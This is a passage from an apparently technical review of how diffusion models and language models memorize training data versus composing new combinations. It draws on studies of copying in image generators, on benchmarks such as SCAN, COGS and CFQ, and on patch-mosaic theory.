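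Two networks of the same design can make the same mistake, however, so their agreement doesn't show that they are right. Kadkhodaie and colleagues, for example, trained networks on simple artificial images for which they partly knew the ideal way to remove noise. The networks came close to the ideal but kept some ripple-like patterns that they should have removed. The researchers attribute this to the networks' built-in bias toward such patterns, which suit photographs better.

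### Why copying comes late in training

A diffusion model is trained to predict a clean training image from a noisy version of it, and its loss is the squared error of the prediction. If the training set contains a single photograph of a face, the model gets the lowest loss by always predicting that photograph, however noisy the input. A network that had learned a general model of faces would have a higher loss, because its predictions would have to account for many possible faces.

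For larger training sets, the best guess is also the weighted average of training images described earlier, which leads every generated image back to one of them. *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025) proves that the function that would generate the true distribution doesn't minimize the loss on a finite training set. It also shows that, for smooth distributions, a fairly small network can approximate the true function, while approximating the function with the lowest loss requires a network whose size grows with the number of training images. A small network may therefore be unable to memorize a large training set. But many networks are large enough to memorize their training sets and still produce new images, because their training stops before they reach the optimum.

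Bonnaire and colleagues measured how long a network trains before it starts copying. They trained networks with about 4 million parameters on sets of small greyscale photographs of faces. Image quality levelled off after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the training set. Copies, by the one-third rule, began to appear after about 300 steps per training image, which is roughly 300,000 steps for 1,024 images and 3 million for 10,000. Between these two points the model produces good new images, and this period lengthens as the training set grows. At these rates, a network trained on fewer than about 330 images would start copying before its image quality levelled off.

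Bonnaire and colleagues used the whole training set in every step, so each network saw each of its images once per step. Larger sets still delayed copying, so the delay doesn't happen only because networks see each image less often when there are more of them. Their explanation is that the function with the lowest loss has a smooth part, which is close to the true function, and a jagged part, which depends on the individual training images. Networks learn smooth functions first, and the jagged part takes longer to learn when there are more images.

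The rule of 300 steps per image comes from training sets in which no picture was much more common than the rest, so it may not apply to Stable Diffusion, which produced copies despite its enormous training set. Somepalli and colleagues suspect that Stable Diffusion overfitted a subset of its data, partly because some pictures appeared in the training set far more often than others.

Marion and Wu found the same linear delay with CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. They varied the size of the training set, the size of the network (from 3 million to 201 million parameters) and the training settings. They counted an output as a copy if its SSCD similarity to a training image exceeded 0.6. More training images delayed copying and improved the best quality the model reached before copying began. Larger networks also improved quality but started copying sooner, so the balance between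 network size and data can't explain both effects.

As described earlier, comparing Marion and Wu's quality scores against training and test photographs didn't reveal the change to copying. The data-copying test also compares training images with fresh ones, but it can detect copying because it measures each image's distance to its nearest training image, which is zero for an exact copy, whereas the quality scores compare whole groups of images. The scores also worsened and then recovered during training, against both sets of photographs, for reasons Marion and Wu couldn't identify, so a change in such a score isn't a sign of copying either.

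### Memorization without copies

A model's outputs can start to depend on its particular training images before it begins copying them. In *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*, Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026) repeated the split-data test throughout training, using 15 networks and sets of 1,024 faces. At first, networks with separate training sets produced increasingly similar faces from the same noise. Their outputs then began to diverge while the test loss, which measures the error in removing noise from unseen faces, was still falling. By the time the test loss reached its minimum, a common point at which to stop training, the networks could produce clearly different faces, some with features of their nearest training images. Yet fewer than one output in 1,000 counted as a copy under the one-third rule.

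To find out why, Garnier-Brun and colleagues used artificial sequences of 16 symbols. They generated each sequence with a hierarchy of rules that expanded one symbol into two, each of those into two more, and so on. This structure let them calculate the ideal way to remove noise. They then added noise to a sequence, had the network remove it, and checked how much of the original it recovered. Early in training, the network recovered training sequences and unseen sequences equally well. When the test loss reached its minimum, the network recovered both better than before, but it had improved more on the training sequences.

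The networks learned the rules for neighbouring symbols first, and they learned much the same rules whichever sequences they trained on. With 12,000 sequences, they had too little data to learn the highest level of the hierarchy fully, and their approximations of it depended on their particular training examples. With 70,000, this dependence was negligible. A network can therefore learn general rules for small parts while still relying on its training examples for how the parts fit together.

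Larger models show a similar effect. Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Beyond Sample Copying*, define structural memorization as a systematic difference in how a model treats training images and unseen ones, whether or not any output is a copy. They measured it by adding the same amount of noise to both kinds of image and comparing the model's errors in removing it:

relative gap = (error on unseen images − error on training images) / error on training images

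If the errors are 110 and 100, the gap is 10 percent. The gap grew with longer training and larger networks, both in existing models trained on ImageNet and in models trained on smaller collections. It was greatest at medium noise levels. Having seen an image before doesn't help much at high noise, where the best guess is close to an average of many images, or at low noise, where the original image is almost visible.

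Kaiser and Kollmann then examined the model's intermediate guesses as it generated new images. With more training, these guesses became more similar to both training and unseen photographs, but the similarity to training photographs increased more. Dividing the training images into narrower classes and giving the model each image's class also widened the gap in noise removal. This suggests that detailed text prompts could encourage memorization, although the experiments included no text-to-image models.

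Both studies show that the training images as a group have influenced the model more than other images from the same source have, which a search for copies can't detect. Neither shows that a user could recover a particular photograph from such a model. Kaiser and Kollmann leave open how their measures relate to copying and to leaks of private data, and conclude that no single measure captures everything.

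### What a distant nearest neighbour leaves open

A model may also have stored individual images that don't appear in its ordinary outputs. Verma, Dileep and colleagues (2026), in *Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, call this latent memorization. To look for it, they add noise to a generated image, let the model remove it, and repeat this up to 500 times. If the model has stored a training image, the sequence may reach that image and stay there. For one model trained on 4,096 faces, 0.1 percent of ordinary outputs were copies, but after 500 rounds more than 30 percent of the sequences had reached a training image. An earlier version of the model produced no copies in ordinary use, but some appeared after repeated rounds. In Stable Diffusion, one sequence started from an image that looked nothing like the training picture it reached after 70 rounds.

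A sequence can settle on an image that the model has not memorized. In an early version of a model trained on CIFAR-10, about half of the sequences at one noise level settled on stripes, nearly uniform colours or other images that matched no single training picture. Verma and colleagues therefore still need to compare each result with its nearest neighbours in the training set. Their method changes which images they check, and it can reveal copies that users would rarely or never see.

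Even if the model hasn't stored anything close to an output, the output could be a blend of several training images, a patchwork of pieces from many of them, or an image that the model composed by a general rule. A distant nearest neighbour is compatible with all three.

Fresh data from the same source can't settle this either. The model that draws only its 30 familiar pairs of colours and shapes, at slightly different sizes, passes the data-copying test if its outputs vary as much as fresh pictures of those pairs do. If two such models were trained on separate pictures of those pairs, their outputs could agree almost perfectly. Neither model would need to be able to draw a green star to get these results, because none appears in the training images, the fresh images or either half of the split data.

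## Testing on combinations withheld from training

To test whether a model can draw a green star without having seen one, researchers must keep green stars out of its training and then ask for one. Such a test needs a set of units, such as colors and shapes, a rule that gives the right answer for every combination, and a division of the combinations into a training set and a test set. Every unit must appear in training, because otherwise the test would require knowledge the model had no chance to acquire. Many of these tests use artificial language instead of pictures, because a short program can generate thousands of examples with their correct answers.

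### SCAN

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands in simplified English. The commands use 13 words, and the model has to translate each one into a sequence of actions, of which there are six. Take "jump opposite left after walk around left". Three rules determine the answer:

- "x around left" means to turn left and do x, four times over.
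- "x opposite left" means to turn left twice and then do x.
- "x after y" means to do y first and then x.

The correct output therefore starts with LTURN WALK four times and ends with LTURN LTURN JUMP.

In one version of the test, "jump" appears in training only as a command on its own. The other verbs appear in all kinds of longer commands, such as "run opposite left after walk around left". If a model has learned the rules from these verbs, it only has to put JUMP where RUN would go.

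Lake and Baroni tested recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time and were then the leading models for translation. The best network in each test scored as follows:

| Test commands | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random 20 percent of all commands | 99.8% |
| Commands that need 24 to 48 actions, after training on up to 22 | 20.8% |
| Longer commands with "turn left", after training on "turn left" alone | 90.3% |
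| Longer commands with "jump", after training on "jump" alone | 1.2% |

The random test commands contained little that was new. Even when Lake and Baroni trained a network on only 2 percent of the commands, every phrase joined by "and" or "after" in a test command also appeared in the training set, about eight times on average.

The results for "turn left" and "jump" differ because of the training outputs. The action LTURN was part of the answer to many other commands, such as "walk left", so the network was trained on it in longer sequences. JUMP appeared only as the answer to "jump". Inside the network, the code for "run" was similar to those for "look" and "walk", with cosine similarities of 0.73 and 0.65, but the code for "jump" had a similarity of at most 0.15 to any other. The network had apparently not learned that jumping is the same sort of thing as running.

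Lake and Baroni conceded that one isolated word may give a network too little evidence of this, so they added some longer "jump" commands to the training set. Accuracy on the remaining "jump" commands rose to 38.3 percent with 8 added examples and 88.4 percent with 32. This gradual improvement does not look much like the discovery of a rule. In *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), Loula and colleagues withheld combinations such as "jump around right", whose words were all familiar from other longer commands. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports that this test produced considerably more evidence of generalization, but that Loula and colleagues still concluded that the networks did not learn to compose.

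### COGS and CFQ

In *COGS* (2020), Kim and Linzen used sentences closer to ordinary English. The model must translate each sentence into a logical formula that records who did what to whom. The benchmark covers 21 types of generalization, most of which concern single words. For example, "hedgehog" appears in training only as the subject of a sentence, and the test uses it as the object. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) describes these cases as filling fixed templates. Other types concern sentence structure. Phrases like "the cake on the plate" appear in training only as objects, and the test uses them as subjects, as in "The pizza in the oven burned."

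Kim and Linzen found the structural cases harder for both recurrent networks and transformers, the design behind today's language models. Transformers score close to 100 percent on many of the single-word cases. But in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) repeated the test with phrases like "the pizza in the oven", and their transformers got none of them right.

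In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) devised a measure of how new a test's combinations are, which SCAN and COGS lack. They used it to build CFQ, a collection of 239,357 questions, many of them about films, that a model has to translate into database queries. If training includes "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", a good test question is "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?", which has the same units in a new combination.

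To apply this idea to the whole collection, Keysers and colleagues recorded which grammar rules had generated each question. The rules are the units, and groups of rules applied together are the combinations. The divergence between a training set and a test set is

divergence = 1 − Σ pᵏ(train)^α × pᵏ(test)^(1−α)

where pᵏ is the share of unit or combination k in each set. It is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the sets have nothing in common. For units, α is 0.5. For combinations it is 0.1, so that what matters most is whether a combination occurs in training at all. Suppose there are two combinations, with shares of 90 and 10 percent in training and 10 and 90 percent in the test. With α = 0.5 the divergence would be 0.40, but with α = 0.1 it is only 0.15, because the model has seen both.

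A program then assigns questions one by one to the training and test sets. It keeps the divergence of units between the sets at or below 0.02 and makes the divergence of combinations as large as possible, about 0.7 in practice. Three kinds of network scored 97 to 99 percent when the questions were divided at random, but only 15 to 19 percent on these divisions, despite training on about 96,000 questions. Across many divisions, accuracy fell steadily as the divergence of combinations increased.

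### Which training sets produce composition

These scores led many researchers to conclude that transformers are bad at recombining structures. Moisio and colleagues blame the training data. COGS has about 400 nouns, so a network sees plenty of evidence that one noun can replace another. But it has only three kinds of noun phrase: names, simple phrases like "a cat", and phrases like "a cat on a mat". A network therefore has little reason to treat noun phrases as interchangeable. Moisio and colleagues call the number of ways to build a phrase of a given type its type diversity. They increased it step by step, without ever adding the withheld combination:

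| Training data (each row adds to the one above) | Accuracy on the withheld structure |
|---|---|
| Original kinds of noun phrase | 1.7% |
| Phrases like "a dog eating a bone" as subjects | 6.2% |
| The same phrases as objects | 16.8% |
| Adjectives | 26.0% |
| Relative clauses | 55.4% |
| Plurals | 69.3% |
| More verb tenses | 73.3% |
| Two artificial kinds of noun phrase | 92.4% |

The amount of data can't explain the improvement, because the training set in the top row was about as large as the largest of the others. Verb tenses, which add no new noun phrases, made much less difference than the variation between runs. Results varied widely from run to run, with a standard deviation of 18 points in the row for relative clauses.

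The researchers then built 120 training sets based on SCAN, varying the number of verbs and of two kinds of larger structure. Accuracy on a withheld item of each type rose from at most about 3 percent to between 60 and 90 percent as the training data included more distinct items of that type, and verbs were no easier than structures. Similarly, the diffusion models trained on coloured shapes needed to see each shape in several colours. But adding variety elsewhere in the data can lower accuracy. With 90 extra verbs, adding 90 kinds of verb phrase reduced accuracy on the withheld verb from 93 to 76 percent, probably because each verb then had fewer examples.

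In the SCAN experiments, adding new structures to the training set raised both accuracy and the divergence between training and test combinations, which conflicts with the CFQ result. In CFQ, higher divergence means that the test questions are less like the training questions, whereas in the SCAN experiments the test stayed the same and the divergence came from extra variety in training. Divergence alone can't show how hard a test is, because it doesn't distinguish between these situations.

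A withheld combination may also be equivalent to one the model saw in training. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to apply sequences of functions to six letters. One function sorts the letters and another returns the most frequent one. Applied to "banana", sorting first gives "aaabnn" and then "a". Taking the most frequent letter first gives "a", which sorting leaves unchanged. Both orders are the same function, which Pruthi and colleagues call composition equivalence, so a model that has learned one order can answer for the other without combining anything.

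One study counted two sequences as equivalent if their outputs matched on at least 1 percent of 1,000 random inputs, then varied how many test sequences had an equivalent in training. Models trained only on final answers scored 4 percent when no test sequence had an equivalent and 70 percent when all did. The result depends heavily on how equivalence is defined. When the threshold was raised to 95 percent of inputs, the models scored 84 percent on test sequences with no equivalents in training under that definition, because many near-equivalents remained in the training data.

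In another set of experiments, every function was a random one-to-one substitution of letters, so no two sequences gave the same results. Models trained on final answers scored zero on withheld sequences of every length from two to six, while models trained to write out the result of each step were nearly perfect.

Both kinds of model, including the kind that writes out the steps, also need what Pruthi and colleagues call module coverage, which means that the functions appear in training in the same positions and next to the same neighbours as in the test. Accuracy fell steadily as the positions in training and test diverged, for example when a function that rarely came first in training often came first in the test.

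### What a model can compose from similarities

Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, explain some failures of this kind mathematically. They analyse kernel models, which are simpler than most neural networks but approximate some of them well. A kernel model's answer is a weighted sum of the new case's similarities to the training cases:

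f(x) = a₁K(x, x₁) + a₂K(x, x₂) + … + aₙK(x, xₙ)

Here K measures the similarity of two inputs, and training sets the weights a. Lippl and Stachenfeld assume that similarity depends only on how many parts two inputs share, so a green star is as similar to a green circle as to a red star. They prove that such a model can only add up values attached to the parts and combinations it saw in training. For inputs with two parts, this means:

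- seen pair: f = value of part 1 + value of part 2 + value of the pair
- new pair: f = value of part 1 + value of part 2

The theorem makes lookup and composition harder to tell apart. A kernel model treats each case according to how closely it resembles training cases, yet it can get new combinations right if the correct answer is a sum of contributions from the parts. It fails on other tasks, such as inferring that A matches C after learning that A matches B and that B matches C.

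Even when the correct answer is a sum, the model may get it wrong because of what Lippl and Stachenfeld call a memorization leak. Suppose the inputs are pairs of symbols that stand for numbers, the model has to add them, and every training pair includes the symbol for 0. From 3 + 0 = 3, the model could assign the whole value to the symbol "3" or to the pair "3, 0". Training favours small weights, so it divides the value between them. If the model represents a single symbol twice as strongly as a pair, the symbol gets 2 and the pair gets 1. The same happens with 0 + 3. The values learned for those pairs don't apply to the new pair 3 + 3, so the model adds only the symbol values and outputs 2 + 2 = 4 instead of 6.

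In general, the model multiplies the correct sum by

m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S)

where S is the strength of each single symbol and p is the number of symbols that training combines with all the others. In the example S is 0.4, which leaves 0.2 for the pair, and p is 1, so m is two thirds. If p were 3, m would be 0.86 and the answer about 5.1.

The other failure is shortcut bias. In a reduced version of their example, a model sorts coloured shapes to the left or right, and a cue tells it whether to go by colour or by shape. Training leaves out blue circles:

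| Object | Correct answer for cue "colour" | Correct answer for cue "shape" |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | left | left |
| Red square | left | right |
| Blue square | right | right |
| Blue circle (withheld) | right | left |

In training, "left" is correct for two of the three objects when the cue is "colour", and "right" is correct for two of the three when it is "shape". The model can therefore answer from the cue and memorize the two exceptions. This gives perfect results in training but the wrong answer for blue circles with either cue. In the full version, each kernel model scored either 100 percent or zero on the withheld combinations, depending on details such as the depth of the corresponding network. Far more models succeeded when the researchers withheld fewer combinations, which made the cue less predictive of the answer.

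Lippl and Stachenfeld found both failures in ordinary image-recognition networks. The networks underestimated the sums of pictured digits, but by less when training covered more pairs. In the sorting task, they did worse than chance when training left out all the critical combinations and better than chance when it left out only some. The theory covers only kernel models, and the researchers did not test it on large language models.

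### Other explanations for the scores

A low score may reflect a difficulty other than composition. In SCAN's test of long commands, the best network improved from 20.8 to 60.2 percent when Lake and Baroni gave it the correct length of each answer. *ReCOGS* (2023) argues that incidental details of the COGS formulas lower the scores. The formulas number their variables by the position of words in the sentence, so moving a phrase from object to subject also puts numbers in places where they never appeared in training. Adding filler words and changing the word order reduced this problem and raised accuracy on the withheld structure from 0 to 20.5 percent. Two other structural tests in COGS require variable names that never occur in training, so they don't test combinations of known units. A test that accepts only exact answers would also give no credit to a model with a memorization leak, which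 adds the right parts but gets the total wrong.

Researchers can address this by changing the suspected difficulty while keeping the withheld combination the same. Moisio and colleagues added phrases like "a dog eating a bone" to COGS as subjects only, which should have fixed the numbering problem, but accuracy was 0.2 percent. When they added the same phrases as both subjects and objects, accuracy was 32 percent. The format of the formulas therefore explains only part of the failure. Some researchers object that the structural test is unfair because the training data don't determine the answer. Moisio and colleagues reply that people easily understand sentences whose subjects have a structure they have never met.

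A high score may come from a shortcut. In *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), Bastings and colleagues argue that SCAN doesn't necessarily test strong generalization. The actions in a SCAN output depend little on one another, so simple models can do well without composing in any interesting way. Even a few errors can reveal a problem. A typical network that scored about 90 percent on "turn left" made 45 errors, all on commands that joined "turn left" or "turn left thrice" to something else. It got "jump right and turn left twice" right but "jump right and turn left" wrong, which is hard to reconcile with a general rule.

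Pruthi and colleagues found signs of a shortcut in a larger model, Llama 3 8B, which they fine-tuned to predict the output of short computer programs. Accuracy improved substantially if the fine-tuning data included other programs that did the same job as the test programs, and only slightly if it didn't. Replacing function names with random strings didn't change this pattern. The researchers propose calling a combination new only if it does something that no training combination does. A test that follows this rule excludes one important shortcut, but a model that passes could still be using another, such as the cue in the sorting task.

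For models trained on web text, nobody can be sure that a combination was withheld. Schmidt, Schubert and Cimiano (2025), in *CompoST*, point out that many developers don't publish their training data, and even when they do, a search can rule out little more than exact matches. It is even harder to be sure that a structure was withheld than a particular sentence. Language models can handle "The pizza in the oven burned", but they were trained on many other sentences with subjects of that form, so their success on COGS is not evidence that they can compose structures they have never seen together.

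Researchers can avoid the problem by training a model from scratch, as in most of the experiments above, but such models are usually small. For large models, they can invent the units or supply them in the prompt, which makes it less likely that the model has already seen the combinations. Prior exposure should raise scores, so it casts more doubt on successes than on failures.

### How language models score

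*COGITAO* (Taoudi-Benchekroun, Troyan and colleagues, 2026) uses puzzles in which a model transforms coloured objects on a grid, for example by moving them up and then rotating them. There are 28 transformations, and small models can learn each one separately. After training on 100,000 examples of two-step sequences, the best small model solved 79 percent of test puzzles when the sequence had appeared in training, but almost none when it had not.

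The researchers also gave large language models five solved examples in a prompt, followed by a new grid and the names of the transformations to apply. These are the numbers of perfect answers out of 50 prompts:

| Model | Sequence shown in the examples | New two-step sequence | New, longer sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39 | 14 | 24 |
| o3 | 19 | 4 | 6 |
| DeepSeek R1T2 | 8 | 0 | 1 |

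All three models did much worse on new sequences. But in the first column, the prompt included a solved example of the requested sequence, so part of the gap may come from having that example. Gemini 3 Pro also did better on longer new sequences than on two-step ones, which suggests that combining steps wasn't the only difficulty. When the prompt used arbitrary codes instead of names, its score fell to 28 on familiar sequences and was 18 on new two-step ones. Newer models have replaced all three, and the best models of late 2026 would probably score higher.

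Schmidt and colleagues tested older models on database questions such as "Who is the spouse of the child of Marian Shields Robinson?" They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on shorter questions that together contained all the parts of the longer ones, then scored how well its retrieved answers matched the correct ones on a scale from 0 to 1. The score fell as the training questions got shorter. It was 0.45 when they could contain up to three quarters of the links in a full question, 0.26 with up to half, and 0.09 with about a quarter.

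In another version, the prompt included solved questions that together covered every part of the new question. The best score was then 0.57, from Llama 3.3. Missing vocabulary can't explain the remaining errors, because the prompt contained every piece of the correct query. The model still had to combine the pieces and write a valid query in a formal language, and the difficulty of writing a valid query may account for some of its mistakes.

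## Checking whether outputs recombine known parts

Researchers can also run the withheld-combination test in reverse. They let the model generate freely, divide each output into units, and check which combinations of units never occur in the training data. This requires a record of the combinations in the training data and a way to recognize the units, usually a separate classifier.

Whether an output is a new combination of known parts depends on what counts as a part. The model that draws only its 30 familiar pairs of colours and shapes, at slightly different sizes, produces a new combination of pixels in almost every picture, but never a new combination of colour and shape.

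### Mosaics of training patches

*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) explains how a diffusion model can make new images by combining small patches of its training images. The theory covers convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image. These networks are local, meaning that each output pixel depends only on a window of nearby input pixels. They are also equivariant, meaning that if the input shifts, the output shifts with it, so the network treats a window the same way wherever it is.

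The argument starts from the weighted average of training images that makes an exactly trained model copy. That formula compares the whole noisy image with whole training images, so every pixel uses the same weights and moves towards the same image. A local network can't compute this, because it has only the window to go on. The best prediction it can make from the window, leaving out a rescaling of the images, is

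prediction for a pixel = Σ wᵢ × (centre pixel of training patch i), with wᵢ proportional to exp(−dᵢ² / 2t)

Here dᵢ is the distance between the window and patch i, and t is the variance of the noise. Pixels that are far apart have different windows and therefore different weights, so they can move towards patches from different photographs. Equivariance widens the choice of patches, because a network with no information about a window's position has to compare that window with patches from every position.

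| Property of the network | What it can generate |
|---|---|
| Neither | Training images |
| Equivariance only | Training images, shifted |
| Locality only | Patches from different training images, each in its original position |
| Both | Patches from any training image, in any position |

As the noise falls, the nearest training patch gets almost all the weight. Kamb and Ganguli prove that, if the process settles, each pixel ends up with exactly the value at the centre of the training patch that best matches the pixel's surroundings. They call the result a patch mosaic.

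The simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white, and uses 3-by-3-pixel windows. Every generated pixel must then be black or white and match the majority of its window. A single black dot on a white background breaks this rule because eight of the nine pixels in its window are white. Stripes two pixels wide satisfy it because six of the nine match. In a 32-by-32 image whose edges wrap around, almost 4.9 million patterns of vertical stripes alone satisfy the rule.

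A training set can cover the possible patches much more easily than the possible images. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026), which extends the theory to images made of discrete values, describes this as a reduction from K^(H×W) possible images to K^(w²) possible patches, where K is the number of values a pixel can take, H and W are the image's height and width, and w is the width of the window. For black-and-white images of 32 by 32 pixels, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible images but only 512 possible patches of 3 by 3. The advantage disappears as the window approaches the size of the image.

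### How well the theory predicts real images

To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli gave their formula and a trained network the same starting noise and compared the two images. They used small pictures of handwritten digits, clothing, faces and the objects in CIFAR-10. The formula has one adjustable setting, the width of the window at each noise level, which they fitted to the trained networks. The window starts wide and shrinks to less than about 5 pixels. They measured r², the share of the variation in the network's image that the formula accounts for. The median was between 0.89 and 0.96, depending on the network and the images.

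The formula also reproduces the networks' mistakes. Some networks drew trousers with three legs or tops with three arms, and the formula did the same from the same noise. Once the window is only a few pixels wide, one part of the image can become a leg without any information about how many legs are elsewhere.

Many image generators use attention, which violates the theory's assumptions by letting distant parts of an image affect each other. For a network with attention trained on CIFAR-10, the median r² between the theory's predictions and the network's outputs was 0.77. A formula that copies whole training images got 0.48 on the same pictures, so even a wrong explanation of how an image was made can score fairly high. In the largest group of outputs, the network seemed to have formed a coherent object from the mosaic the theory predicted.

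*Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* (2024) gives a similar account. Except at high noise, averaging training patches approximated a trained network's predictions better than averaging whole images did, and the best patch size shrank as the noise fell.

But locality can't be the whole explanation. In *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, Levine and Weiss (2026) trained variants of one network on the same 1,000 faces and started them all from the same noise. Among other things, they varied the number of pooling layers, which shrink the image inside the network. With more pooling layers, each output pixel depends on a larger area of the input.

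| Network | Generated images |
|---|---|
| 4 pooling layers | Mostly copies |
| 3 pooling layers (standard) | New, fairly realistic faces |
| 2 pooling layers | Highly distorted faces |
| 3 pooling layers, fewer channels | Blurred faces |
| 3 pooling layers, edges that wrap around | Images that ignore where features belong |

The three networks with three pooling layers have windows of the same size, so window size can't explain why their images differ. Levine and Weiss also trained networks with no locality. One with a middle layer of 1,000 units copied its training images, but those with 500 and 100 units produced new ones.

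Researchers also disagree about where locality comes from. According to *Sparsely Supervised Diffusion* (2026), Lukoianov and colleagues showed that it arises mainly from correlations between pixels in the training images rather than from the network's design. Levine and Weiss reply that all their networks had the same training images, yet some copied and others didn't. This shows that design affects whether a network copies, but Lukoianov and colleagues could still be right about locality, since a network could learn from the data to ignore distant pixels.

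Their result also seems to conflict with *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (2026), which reports that independently trained models often turn the same noise into nearly identical images, even when their designs differ. The amount of data may explain the conflict, since a model's design affects its images much more when it is trained on 1,000 faces than when it is trained on a large collection.

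### Is a mosaic a composition?

A mosaic arranges known patches in new ways, following the rule that each pixel must fit its surroundings, so in a limited sense it is a composition. But for each pixel, the formula works much like lookup, finding the closest stored patch and returning its centre. Compositional generalization also requires the new combination to be correct, and trousers with three legs are incorrect even when every pixel fits its surroundings.

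A mosaic can include details that appear in no training image, such as the border between two stripes in the black-and-white example. The formula copies the centre pixel of a training patch exactly, but the rest of the output patch only has to resemble that training patch more than any other training patch.

The more serious limit is that a mosaic combines parts that lie in different places, such as the wheels of one car and the body of another. A green star is harder because its colour and shape occupy the same pixels. Like blending, the formula has no step that separates colour from shape, so it would produce a green star only if green patches from other figures happened to fit together into one. Some of the diffusion models that Sethi and colleagues trained drew every withheld pair correctly, so they had probably learned something that the patch theory leaves out.

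### New combinations of concepts

In *Bias and Generalization in Deep Generative Models*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2018) studied when image models begin to produce new combinations of concepts without being asked to. They used GANs and VAEs, two older types of generative model. In one experiment, each image showed one of 1,000 possible three-digit numbers in handwritten digits, and the training images included between 10 and 160 of these numbers. In another, each image showed a multicoloured disc that varied in size, position and proportion of red. There were about 2,000 possible combinations, of which 10 to 400 appeared in training.

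Zhao and colleagues measured two things:

- Recall is the share of the training combinations that the model generates.
- Precision is the share of the generated combinations that were in training.

If a model trained on 100 numbers generates all of them and 300 others, its recall is 100 percent and its precision is 25 percent. The researchers ignored any combination that appeared less than a tenth as often as a typical training combination, to keep stray errors from counting as new combinations.

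Recall of the training combinations was very high throughout. Models trained on 10 to 20 combinations produced almost nothing else, while those trained on about 100 also produced many new ones. Halving or doubling the number of training images made no difference, and neither did varying the network's size between 3 million and 24 million parameters.

Images of two objects gave a similar result. In training, the researchers showed one pair of shapes, such as a ring and a cone, in only about a quarter of the colour pairs. With 4 shape pairs and 4 colour pairs, the model rarely drew the restricted shapes in new colour pairs. With 9 of each, it drew them in all the colour pairs about equally often, though the restricted shapes still made up about the same share of the images as in training.

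When a model generates freely, there is no request to compare the output with, so a new combination may be a success or a mistake. For example, a three-digit number missing from the training data is a success if the aim is to draw any three-digit number, but an error if only the training numbers are allowed. Zhao and colleagues mention swans, which a model shouldn't draw in every colour just because it has learned colours and birds separately.

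Some of the new combinations may also come from imprecision. When every training image had six dots, the generated images had between four and nine. When the training discs were 30 or 40 percent red, the most common result was 35 percent. A disc that comes out a little too red or too large could count as a new combination even though the model recombined nothing. This is less of a worry for the three-digit numbers, because a small error doesn't turn a 3 into a 7.

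### Learning to combine two concepts

Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, trained diffusion models on large red, large blue and small red circles. During training, they repeatedly prompted the models for a small blue circle, a combination withheld from the training data, and scored the outputs separately for colour and size. Plotting one score against the other gives a path through what they call concept space.

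At first the path led towards one of the training classes. If the two sizes differed more than the two colours, the model got the size right and drew something like a small red circle. If the colours differed more, it drew something like a large blue one. Park and colleagues call this concept memorization, but it fits the definition of lookup used here. Later the path turned sharply towards the small blue circle. A researcher who stopped training early would therefore conclude that the model couldn't compose, when longer training might have shown that it could.

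The turn came before the model could answer ordinary requests. To get a small blue circle in other ways, the researchers separately tried changing the network's internal activity in the direction associated with blue and exaggerating the colour in the request, for example from 60 to 70 percent blue. Each method worked in all five training runs after about 6,000 steps. With ordinary requests, some runs needed about 8,000 steps and others never succeeded.

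An exaggerated request supplies part of the missing colour, so success with it is weaker evidence than success with an ordinary request. But the same exaggeration failed earlier in training, which means the network had learned something in between. A model that fails a request may therefore still have the parts and the means to combine them. In a more extreme case, a model was trained on photographs of faces that included no women in hats. It still didn't draw women in hats on request after 2 million steps, although changes to its internal activity had produced them from about 500,000 steps.

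Incomplete labels can keep a model from separating two concepts. Park and colleagues trained models on red triangles, red circles and blue circles, and removed the word "red" from some of the labels for red triangles. As they removed it more often, the models responded to requests for a blue triangle by drawing purple triangles and eventually red ones. Park and colleagues suggest that an image generator may draw a red strawberry when asked for a yellow one for the same reason, since captions rarely mention that a strawberry is red.

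### Design choices that help or hinder

Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*, compared two model designs. DiT is a diffusion model and predicts continuous values. MaskGIT divides an image into tokens from a fixed list, as a language model does with text, and learns to fill in missing ones. The researchers trained both on four of the eight combinations of three features, such as gender, hair colour and smile. DiT did much better than MaskGIT on the hardest test combinations, which differed from every training combination in at least two features.

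To find out why, Farid and colleagues used two intermediate designs, so that they could change one property at a time.

| Model | Fills in missing parts | Predicts | Hardest new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaskGIT | yes | tokens from a fixed list | poor |
| GIVT | yes | continuous values | much better |
| MAR | yes | continuous values, by diffusion | good |
| DiT | no | continuous values, by diffusion | good |

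The largest improvement came from replacing tokens with continuous values. Diffusion helped less, and filling in missing parts did no harm. DiT's final results were about the same whether the program that compressed the images used continuous or discrete codes. MaskGIT composed better when the researchers added a training task that involved continuous values inside the network, but still not as well as the continuous models.

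DiT generalized consistently when the labels gave exact values, such as a precise hue, but less reliably when they gave only categories, such as "red". When each feature had a 10 percent chance of being missing from the training label, DiT failed completely on several new combinations, even though the test requests named every feature. Results were worst when labels used categories and also left out features, as ordinary captions do.

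Most of these experiments used simple pictures with two values per feature. Farid and colleagues also trained two versions of a driving-video model, one continuous and one token-based, on data that left out two of the six combinations of time of day and turn direction. They scored the generated videos by checking whether the most similar real videos had the requested features. Even the continuous version scored below 50 percent on the withheld combinations (47 and 43 percent), and the token version scored 18 and 14 percent.

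### Counting combinations of skills

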